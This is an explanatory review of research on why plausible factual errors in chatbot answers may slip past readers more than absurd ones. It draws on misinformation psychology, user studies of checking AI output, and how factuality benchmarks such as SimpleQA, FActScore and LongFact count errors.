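In Tarrowby's biography, the wrong graduation year comes just before the gardening prize, and the wrong dose and the invented quote come after it. Suppose a reader always spots the prize, and catches 10% of plausible errors normally but 40% once suspicious. On average, they will believe 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1 of the three plausible errors. If the developer then trains the model only to stop inventing absurd prizes, the biography's factuality score rises from 60% to 70%, but the reader believes 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 errors. The percentages are invented, but Loftus's result implies that removing only the obvious errors can leave readers believing more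 false statements than before.

Developers should still remove absurd errors, because some readers would believe them and others would start doubting true statements as well. Absurd errors may also protect readers less outside the laboratory. Loftus's participants had seen the wallet and the rest of the scene, so they could compare the account with what they remembered. A stranger reading Tarrowby's biography has no such memory, and the year will look fine however closely they read. Suspicion helps that reader only if it leads them to look the year up.

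A warning can have some of the same effect without a false statement. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews half a century of research on the misinformation effect. Early studies found that warnings helped mainly when they came before the misinformation. Later evidence is more mixed. One meta-analysis found that warnings given afterwards cut the effect by nearly half, though in some studies they did nothing. Warnings about specific items worked much better than general ones.

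The source of the information can also make people wary. In a 1980 experiment, Dodd and Bradshaw told some participants that misleading questions about a car accident came from the lawyer of the driver who had caused it, and the misinformation effect disappeared. Readers of a chatbot's answer seldom have such a reason to be wary.

### What repetition adds

Repetition can make readers more likely to accept a false detail. In one experiment that Loftus and colleagues describe, people watched a film of a burglary and then answered questions containing misinformation. They were more likely to accept a false suggestion if they met it three times rather than once, and more likely still if it came in different forms rather than, say, always in writing. People would therefore be more likely to accept a wrong year if they read it in a chatbot's answer, saw it again in a printed programme, and then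 heard it in the chair's introduction.

Repetition makes general claims more believable too. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation of this *illusory truth effect* is that people find familiar statements easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth.

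Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repeating a false statement raised its truth ratings even among people who knew the correct answer. For example, one statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, and some participants could name the right garment. As with the Moses illusion, participants had the knowledge but did not always use it.

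How plausibility changes the effect of repetition is less clear. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand reported in 2018 that repetition did not increase belief in completely absurd statements, such as that the Earth is a perfect square. A year later, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested statements across the whole range of plausibility and concluded that repetition increases belief in all of them about equally. They suggest that people are so far from believing an absurd claim that a small increase isn't visible. If so, repeating the gardening prize would not make it noticeably more believable, but the same small increase could make a reader who already thinks the year was 1994 sure of it.

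### When errors become rare

Language models make fewer errors than they used to, which may make the remaining ones harder to notice. The evidence comes mainly from *visual search*, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

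Over 1,000 images, the searchers would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the images contained one, and 3 of 10 when only 1% did. Targets would fall by a factor of 50, but misses by a factor of only about 12. If readers missed errors in text in the same way, a fall in the error rate would make them safer, but by less than the size of the fall suggests.

The effect also occurs among professionals at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers added cancer cases to the normal workload of a practice of 14 radiologists. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer, and the radiologists missed a larger share of cancers than when they read a set in which cancer was common. The effect is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven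 remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Detection rose only when the group mixed in bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, which also produced more false alarms.

There is less evidence on errors in text, but some of it is consistent with these findings. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh varied how many of their questions were distorted, and participants caught more of the distortions when they were more common. That supports the rare-target effect for errors that readers have the knowledge to recognise. There is little basis for applying the percentages from visual search to chatbots, because a searcher who looks directly at a weapon in an X-ray can recognise it, while a reader who doesn't know the correct date can't spot a wrong one by looking again. Readers could still be less inclined to check such details when errors are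 rare.

Even people whose task is to find errors miss many of them. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, participants overlooked 39% of mistakes in spelling, grammar and meaning, but when the experimenters marked the mistakes, participants failed to correct only 7%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in noticing the mistakes. Readers can find mistakes of these kinds without looking anything up, so factual errors are likely to be harder to notice.

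### Small effects on many people

The experiments so far test whether one person notices one error, not whether unnoticed errors do more harm overall than glaring ones. The closest thing to a measurement of overall harm comes from social media. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged links that still encouraged doubts about COVID-19 vaccines. Many of the unflagged stories came from mainstream newspapers and were factually accurate but misleading.

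The researchers defined impact as exposure combined with persuasion. To measure persuasion, they ran experiments with 18,725 people in total, testing how headlines from 130 stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. From these results, the researchers used machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. They then weighted each link's predicted effect by its views. In outline, for the platform's 233 million American users:

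impact per user = sum over links of (views × effect per view) ÷ number of users

The flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, and the unflagged sceptical links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported the audience figures behind the gap: flagged links had 8.7 million views, 0.3% of all views of vaccine links, while a single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination reached more than 50 million people.

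Running the formula backwards gives a rough check. An impact of 0.05 points across 233 million users, divided by 8.7 million views, is about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points by which false claims lowered intentions in the experiments. The estimate still assumes that survey answers carry over to real behaviour, and it leaves out much of what people saw. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* notes that the study covers links but not videos, photos or text that users posted directly.

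The study supports one part of the case about plausible errors, which is that the falsehoods checkers catch can be a small part of the total harm. But it is a poor guide to how large the difference would be for chatbots. The *Tribune* story misled people by making a rare event prominent, which is closer to careless speech than to a wrong graduation year, and it contained no false detail for a reader to miss. Fact-checkers did the flagging, so the comparison does not separate errors that ordinary readers notice from those they miss. Facebook also reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so part of the 46-fold gap may reflect successful moderation.

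One newspaper story can reach 50 million people, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a false detail reaches many people only if the model keeps repeating it or somebody publishes it. The vaccine stories also all pushed readers in the same direction, so their effects could add up. Wrong dates and invented quotes push in no particular direction, so their harm can't be totalled on a single scale such as the intention to get vaccinated.

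Per view, the flagged links were more persuasive than the unflagged ones, but they did less damage in total because far fewer people saw them. A claim about microchips in vaccines may look absurd to a fact-checker and still change a reader's mind, so an evaluator who gave it little weight because it seemed obviously false would be guessing how readers would react.

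## How often do users notice or check errors in AI answers?

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) is an early experiment that directly tested how people react to false statements in AI answers. The researchers took 54 questions from an existing benchmark and had GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, write three answers to each. One was true, one contained a minor fabrication and one contained a major fabrication. Each of 419 American adults read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

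| Answer | Warning | Mean rating | Accepted | Unsure | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 3.98 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| True | Yes | 4.00 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Minor fabrication | No | 3.29 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Minor fabrication | Yes | 3.13 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Major fabrication | No | 2.56 | 27% | 24% | 48% |
| Major fabrication | Yes | 2.30 | 23% | 20% | 57% |

Without a warning, participants accepted half of the minor fabrications and rejected only a quarter. That quarter slightly overstates how many they detected, because they also rejected 9% of the true answers. They rejected major fabrications about twice as often as minor ones.

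The warning made participants more doubtful of both kinds of fabrication but not of true answers, which is a better result than Levine's account of general warnings predicts. Two-thirds of the answers were false, and some were very odd, so participants may already have had doubts that the warning encouraged them to act on. The warning had no significant effect on how often they clicked to like or share an answer.

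Some of the minor fabrications were not subtle. When the question was what colour the Sun looks from space, the true answer was white. The major fabrication was neon green, which space agencies supposedly keep secret, and the minor one was pale violet. Violet is less absurd than neon green but still surprising, and the answer itself began with the word "surprisingly". The researchers had told GPT-3.5 to change small details or add an exciting twist, which an unremarkable error would not have.

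Another minor fabrication was much closer to a plausible error. It gave Napoleon's height as 5 feet 4 inches instead of 5 feet 6½ and called him notably short for his time, which many people already believe. The averages combine answers like this with ones like the violet Sun, so they don't measure how often readers catch the least surprising errors. Readers probably accept a graduation year that is off by two years well over half the time.

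### Missing steps, invented details and unsafe drafts

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of error by giving 800 crowd workers one case each. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step argument about whether somebody's behaviour was morally acceptable. Some arguments were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction, or inserted a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. The worker then judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

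Workers reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound arguments, so removing a step raised the rate by only 24 points. Missing steps, the type of error workers noticed least, were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models.

An omission is not a false statement, though, and some workers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. The figure for invented details is more relevant to plausible errors, but it comes from people who could compare the argument with a picture beside it, unlike a stranger reading Ruth Tarrowby's biography.

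Workers were also less likely to report errors when the argument was worded confidently. They reported errors in 41% of arguments that used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", compared with 50% of those that used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". The confident wording did not increase their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the model.

Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test whether 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area would catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. The doctors received 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained *seeded errors*, which are mistakes that researchers plant in a text to see who catches them.

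Most of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Epocrates, a medical reference service, puts the number at 13 to 15 per error and reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. If those percentages apply to each draft, seven to nine doctors sent it unedited, and another four to eight edited it without fixing the error. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the doctors nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

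*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a 2025 study of the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. An error in an unused draft does no harm, but low use is not evidence of careful review, because the system drafted a reply to every message and most messages never received a reply.

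Human review can remove most errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was at the consultation can compare the note with what was said, much as Park's crowd workers could look at the picture. The paper adds that omissions may still be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

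*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people used a model to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the model's responses. People who relied on the model too much tended to read the task carelessly and paste in whole paragraphs of its text. Some of them hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway.

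### Would people catch more errors in everyday use?

Most of these experiments probably overestimate how many plausible errors people notice. Nahar and colleagues asked for an accuracy rating after every answer, and Park and colleagues asked directly whether there was an error. In Levine's terms, these questions trigger doubt, and people using a chatbot in everyday life aren't asked them.

Errors were also much more common in these studies than in ordinary use. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, 12 of every 18 answers were false, and a participant who read early on that the Sun is neon green had good reason to distrust later answers. The doctors saw four bad drafts in 18, which is closer to normal, but a hospital would stop using a product with that error rate. If errors in text behave like rare targets in visual search, people will miss a larger share of them when they are less frequent.

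The lack of stakes has the opposite effect, because people with more to lose may read more carefully, and they can also look things up. A crowd worker loses nothing by accepting a false account of Napoleon's height, while a doctor who sends a patient bad advice may cause real harm and face a complaint. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment took a median of just under 16 minutes over the whole survey, less than a minute per answer, so they can't have done much research. But doctors at work are also short of time, and the simulation did not include the pressure of waiting patients.

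The effect of the models' age on the results is harder to judge. GPT-3.5 was instructed to invent false statements, whereas an ordinary question doesn't call for a surprising detail. Current models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes come from gaps in their knowledge. Such mistakes are more likely to resemble the wrong year than the violet Sun, which would make them harder to notice. The exact percentages from 2024 should therefore not be applied to a chatbot in 2026, although surprising errors are probably still easier to notice than unsurprising ones.

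### What people say about checking and what they do

Plausible errors need not mislead people who routinely check AI answers, and many people say they check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. An open-ended question asked whether, why and how people check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

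About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. The true share is probably higher, because they mentioned this unprompted. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for a suspicious result may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to detect.

Other respondents check when the topic is important, when the answer is for work, or when a mistake would embarrass them. This habit can catch plausible errors because it depends on how the reader plans to use the answer, not on how the answer looks. If many people check this way, the plausible errors they miss will tend to be less serious. The exceptions are errors whose importance the reader doesn't recognise, such as a wrong dose in what looks like a routine biography.

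People also mean different things by checking. Only a quarter of respondents' answers mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Some respondents read it for grammar, tone or relevance, which would not expose a false date. The review by Blanchard and colleagues therefore separates *scepticism* (recognising that an answer may need checking), *verification* (comparing it with another source) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification. For example, an organiser might search for Tarrowby and find the same wrong year on a page that copied it from a chatbot. The organiser would have attempted to verify the year, but would become more confident in the error.

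Users who don't check AI answers commonly said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others said they used AI only for entertainment, or had stopped checking after good experiences.

Surveys that ask about regular checking report lower rates. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. It also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content. These figures are compatible with the 75% in Kelley's survey, because people who rarely check still count as checking "at least sometimes".

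Logs of what people do are better evidence than their own accounts of what they do. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 adults in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Some results pages included an AI summary with links to its sources. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* gives the results as shares of visits rather than of users. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of the visits that had one.

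A click is only a rough measure of checking. People may click on a source to read more rather than to verify the summary, and those who don't click may already know the answer or run a second search. Many searches are also too trivial to check. The pages with and without summaries probably answered different kinds of question, so the summary may not account for the whole drop from 15% to 8%. Even so, people almost never used the links provided.

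The survey and the logs can both be accurate. Suppose everyone gets the same number of AI answers, and three-quarters of people check one in 50 while the rest check none. Then 75% of people can truthfully say they check at least sometimes, but only 1.5% of answers are checked. Detectability depends on the share of answers checked, because an error gets through whenever nobody checks the answer containing it. To estimate that share more closely, researchers would have to ask people about the last answer they used rather than about their habits.

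### Which errors users remember and which they meet

Like a user-flagged sample, people's own accounts of hallucinations include only the ones they detected. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer-engineering students for examples of hallucinations and how they identify them. Slightly more than half of the usable comments about identification described judging the answer by how it came across, and nearly half of those said that it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. One student said a hallucination shows "when the answer is illogical and clearly incorrect". Students who rely on this method will conclude that most hallucinations are obvious.

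The other comments described verification, and about 70% of these mentioned checking other sources, such as a textbook or a lecturer's slides. One student had asked for a scientist's biography, looked the person up online and found that some of the facts were wrong or invented. The remaining 30% described going back to the same model, for instance by asking the question again to see whether the answer changed. Repeating the question would have exposed the three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

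Incorrect or non-existent references were the most common complaint, making up almost a quarter of the comments about types of hallucination. An invented reference usually looks ordinary, but a student who looks for the paper soon finds that it doesn't exist. References may draw so many complaints partly because they are easy to check and students have to look them up. An invented quotation in the middle of a paragraph could be just as common without anyone complaining.

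Finding the errors users miss requires checking conversations that nobody complained about. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, did this on a small scale as part of a study of PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries conversed with AI models and chose between their responses. Most of the 50 cases they examined were about recommendations, feelings or opinions rather than facts. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error.

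Most of the false statements were plausible. Many were numbers that were slightly wrong, or invented titles of books by real authors. Some were "zombie statistics", wrong figures that even reputable sources repeat. Two errors concerned health, one of them an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the United States. Users did not always notice the mistakes, and in two cases a user chose the response with the most mistakes. Developers use choices like these to train models, so a user who fails to notice an error can reward it.

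With only 12 factual responses, the error rate is very uncertain. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The models were also old. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't give a count of plausible and implausible errors, and they judged plausibility after finding out what was false. But unlike the students' examples, their sample could include errors that no user had noticed. The errors in it were mostly plausible, which supports the suspicion that user reports give a distorted picture.

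In two of the conversations, how users judged the answers depended heavily on what they already knew or believed. One user, an expert on Italian comics, tested the model until it invented something, and could catch errors that would have fooled almost anyone else. Another asked whether COVID-19 vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda because they didn't match the user's expectations.

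### General and targeted warnings

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. The experiment with GPT-3.5 gives some reason to think such notices help, but later studies are less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) gave participants information meant to discredit AI as a source. Participants then trusted AI less in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much.

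The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Nahar's participants had to rate every answer, so they could act on a warning just by choosing a lower number. A student acting on the same warning has to decide which part of the advice is wrong and find something better, and the warning doesn't help with either. Many people also already know that AI makes mistakes, as 70% of Kelley's respondents did. They disliked being reminded of this but responded well to advice to double-check the results, and some wanted to know how.

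A more specific warning can help readers decide what to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) made people better at catching an AI system's errors in three tasks by describing the situations in which it tended to fail. For biographies, a warning that graduation years and quotations are often wrong could prompt a reader to check the date of Tarrowby's degree even though it doesn't look odd.

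Blanchard and colleagues distinguish *category-based* scepticism, which comes from knowing that some kinds of content are riskier than others, from *output-based* scepticism, which comes from something in the answer itself, such as a contradiction. Only category-based scepticism is much use against a plausible error in a coherent answer. However, none of the studies they reviewed compared different categories of content, so those studies don't show whether users look harder at a dose or a quotation than at other statements.

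Software can also highlight individual sentences that may be wrong. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI answers, some of which contained deliberate errors. They could open the documents to check. They got 78% of the questions right with no highlighting, 84% when GPT-5 highlighted suspect sentences, and 88% when it used different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences. Adding a written explanation did not raise the score further, although participants tended to rank the versions with more information as more useful.

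GPT-5's highlights were about 97% accurate because it could compare every sentence with the documents. Accuracy was lower in a follow-up where the researchers deliberately swapped the labels. If a biography had no source to check against, a highlighter would need more information than the model that wrote it had. If it marked only the gardening prize, readers might assume the unmarked graduation year was correct.

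Links to sources make an answer easier to check, but they don't show which sentences need checking. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in which sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. But participants in an experiment may be more willing to open a link than search engine users, who opened one in 1% of visits.

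### How noticed errors change later use

Noticing an error can affect how people treat every later answer. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly.

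The researchers drew a random price after each bid to give participants a reason to bid what they thought the tool was worth. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant used the tool and paid the price rather than the bid. Bidding too low could therefore mean missing a good deal, and bidding too high could mean overpaying.

Seeing more errors reduced people's willingness to use the tool only slightly. Their average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of 20 cents compared with the actual 6. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could do that.

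Average bids after errors on easy and hard diagrams were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, since a tool that fails at something simple seems less predictable. The result is weak evidence against the idea that a foolish mistake damages trust much more than an understandable one. But the experiment tested errors such as a missing box in a diagram, not ones as ridiculous as a Nobel Prize for Gardening.

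Participants in the experiment saw whether each diagram was right, but people reading factual answers see only the errors they catch. Suppose two chatbots each get five answers in ten wrong, and users notice all five of the first chatbot's errors but only one of the second's. If users bid as the participants did, they would pay $0.21 for the first chatbot and $0.27 for the second, although the second would mislead them far more often.

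Results from Park and colleagues fit this prediction. They asked workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they would trust the model to make similar judgments. Workers who reported an error in a flawed argument averaged 1.99. Those who missed it averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound arguments, so there was no sign that a missed error lowered trust. The researchers did not control who noticed the error, so part of the gap between the two groups may exist because workers who already distrusted the model looked harder.

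Many people still trust AI as much after noticing its errors. Of the users surveyed in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant loss. A few lost trust during the survey, when it showed them an example of a hallucination. One of them said that the example made them doubt every answer AI had ever given them. This person had presumably seen hallucinations before without noticing them.

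Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked more after noticing errors. One explained, "I've come across obvious errors so it's hard to completely trust responses". Loftus found a similar effect in her brown wallet experiment, where a blatant mistake made people wary of subtler ones. Other respondents checked at first but stopped once the answers seemed reliable. If developers remove mainly the errors that users notice, more people are likely to stop checking, even if wrong years and invented quotes are as common as before.

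## Which errors do factuality benchmarks sample and count?

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that people can compare models. In most factuality benchmarks, somebody chooses the prompts in advance and a grader checks every answer, so a wrong graduation year counts against the model even if a reader would not have doubted it. The main exception is the user-flagged sample, which relies on users noticing errors. OpenAI used such samples for several of the hallucination results it published in 2026.

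### Short questions about obscure facts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models got it wrong, which removed most common knowledge. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people's names. A hypothetical question of this kind is "In what year did Ruth Tarrowby receive her medical degree?"

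Nearly all the errors that short-answer tests produce are plausible. A model that gets the year of an obscure event wrong will answer with another year, and it has little opportunity to make an absurd claim. Plausible errors therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors in these tests than in ordinary conversations.

How much those errors count depends on how evaluators treat "I don't know". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for models that could not search the web. (A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found.) The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

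| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |

The two small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, answered about the same number of questions correctly. But o4-mini guessed on almost all the rest, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues object to accuracy-only scoring because it rewards guessing. Such scoring also doesn't account for the fact that readers can always see when a model has declined to answer but often can't tell when it has guessed.

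Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, penalises guesses in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores zero:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ questions

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", calculated as in the last column of the table. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, scored about 50% for accuracy and 89% for hallucination. Out of 100 questions, that means about 50 right answers, 44 or 45 wrong ones and 5 or 6 refusals, for an index of around 5. It does not mean that 89% of the model's answers were false. OpenAI's definition divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give a hallucination rate of about 45% for the same result.

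A benchmark's answer key can also contain plausible errors. OpenAI's researchers estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong or disputable. In 2025, Google researchers made a 1,000-question version called SimpleQA Verified. They removed duplicates, corrected or discarded doubtful answers, and balanced the topics.

PersonQA, an in-house OpenAI test, is the closest of these to Tarrowby's case because its questions are about people. In April 2025, o3 gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also gave more right answers, 59% compared with 47%, because it attempted more questions. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not include PersonQA.

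Short questions are less useful for testing which claims a model adds unprompted. Someone who asks for Tarrowby's graduation year knows which fact they are getting and can decide whether to check it, unlike someone who comes across it in a biography. Short questions also give a model almost no opportunity to invent a quotation.

### Long answers split into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind Tarrowby's score of 60%. The researchers asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and counted a claim as correct if Wikipedia supported it. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Errors were more common in biographies of obscure people and towards the end of an answer. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but evaluators still use the method.

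FActScore counts every error equally, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that evaluations overlook plausible errors. Three of the four errors in Tarrowby's biography are plausible, so they account for three-quarters of the lost points. Counting this way gives the most weight to the most common kind of error, which for current models is probably the plausible kind.

FActScore also penalises invented quotes, because any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support counts against the model. But true statements missing from Wikipedia count against it too. Graders who search the whole web can confirm more true statements.

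Even a plain count depends on how the evaluator splits the text. "Won the 2011 Nobel Prize for Gardening" could be one false claim or three: that Tarrowby won a Nobel Prize, that it was for gardening, and that she won it in 2011. If it is three, the biography has twelve claims, six of them false, and the wrong year elsewhere in the biography accounts for a sixth of the lost points rather than a quarter. An absurd error can therefore count for more than a wrong date because it takes more words to state.

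*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) extended the approach with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and checked claims with web searches. Its authors wanted to reward answers that contain enough information as well as few errors, so they combined two quantities. *Precision* is the share of checked claims that the search results support. *Recall* is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts a reader is assumed to want, up to a maximum of one. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, and S below K, it simplifies to

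score = 2S ÷ (S + N + K)

If K is 64, Tarrowby's biography scores 12 ÷ 74, or 16%. Adding one more claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's probability of being supported is greater than S ÷ (S + N + K), which is half the current score. For this biography the threshold is 8%, so adding the name of Tarrowby's school would raise the expected score even if the name had only a one-in-ten chance of being right. For a much better answer, with 60 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, the threshold is 47%. The formula counts every plausible error, but it can still reward a model for adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

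OpenAI used prompts from FActScore and LongFact to test GPT-5 but reported only claim-level error rates, which avoids this incentive. According to OpenAI, o3 first listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then looked up the claims in batches of ten and marked each true, false or unsure. The model gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without web access.

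Two steps in this procedure could affect how plausible errors in particular are counted. A false detail that o3 classifies as irrelevant to the prompt is never checked, and Loftus's research suggests that people most easily absorb false information about peripheral details. An invented quote is likely to be labeled "unsure", so the error rate depends on whether evaluators count that label as an error.

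### Answers checked against a document

In other tests the model works from a document, and a claim counts as an error if the document doesn't support it. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, has 1,719 tasks with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer passes only if it does what the user asked and the document supports everything in it. A single plausible error, such as an altered date, is therefore enough to fail an answer, but it doesn't change the score if the answer also contains an absurd error.

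Google later added tests of how well models answer from memory, search and interpret images. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%.

Vectara, a company that sells search software, asks models to summarise articles and reports the share of summaries that are inconsistent with the source. On the longer and harder set of articles it introduced in late 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all had rates above 10%. Here too, a summary with one small unsupported detail counts the same as one that is mostly invented.

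RAGTruth is unusual in labelling some errors "evident" and others "subtle". Niu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses that six models had written from supplied material. Annotators marked the words that contradicted the material or added to it, then labelled each error.

However, the labels describe how clearly the text departs from the source, not how it would look to someone without the source. A wrong name or number is an "evident" conflict, while a "subtle" conflict changes the meaning, for instance by using a term that implies a different severity. If the source gives Tarrowby's graduation year as 1996, "1994" is an evident error in RAGTruth, although hardly any reader would notice it. Counting only the "subtle" labels would therefore miss some of the best examples of plausible errors. To measure plausibility, annotators would have to judge the text before seeing the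 source.

### Specialist questions, real conversations and news

HalluHard (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, each with follow-up questions. Models have to cite sources, and the graders retrieve those sources to check whether they support the answers. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time.

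HalluHard counts both references that don't exist and real references that don't support the claim. The second kind is harder to detect, because a search for the title finds a real source, and the reader has to open it and find the relevant passage. HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard, so its 30% figure doesn't estimate how often people encounter errors in ordinary use.

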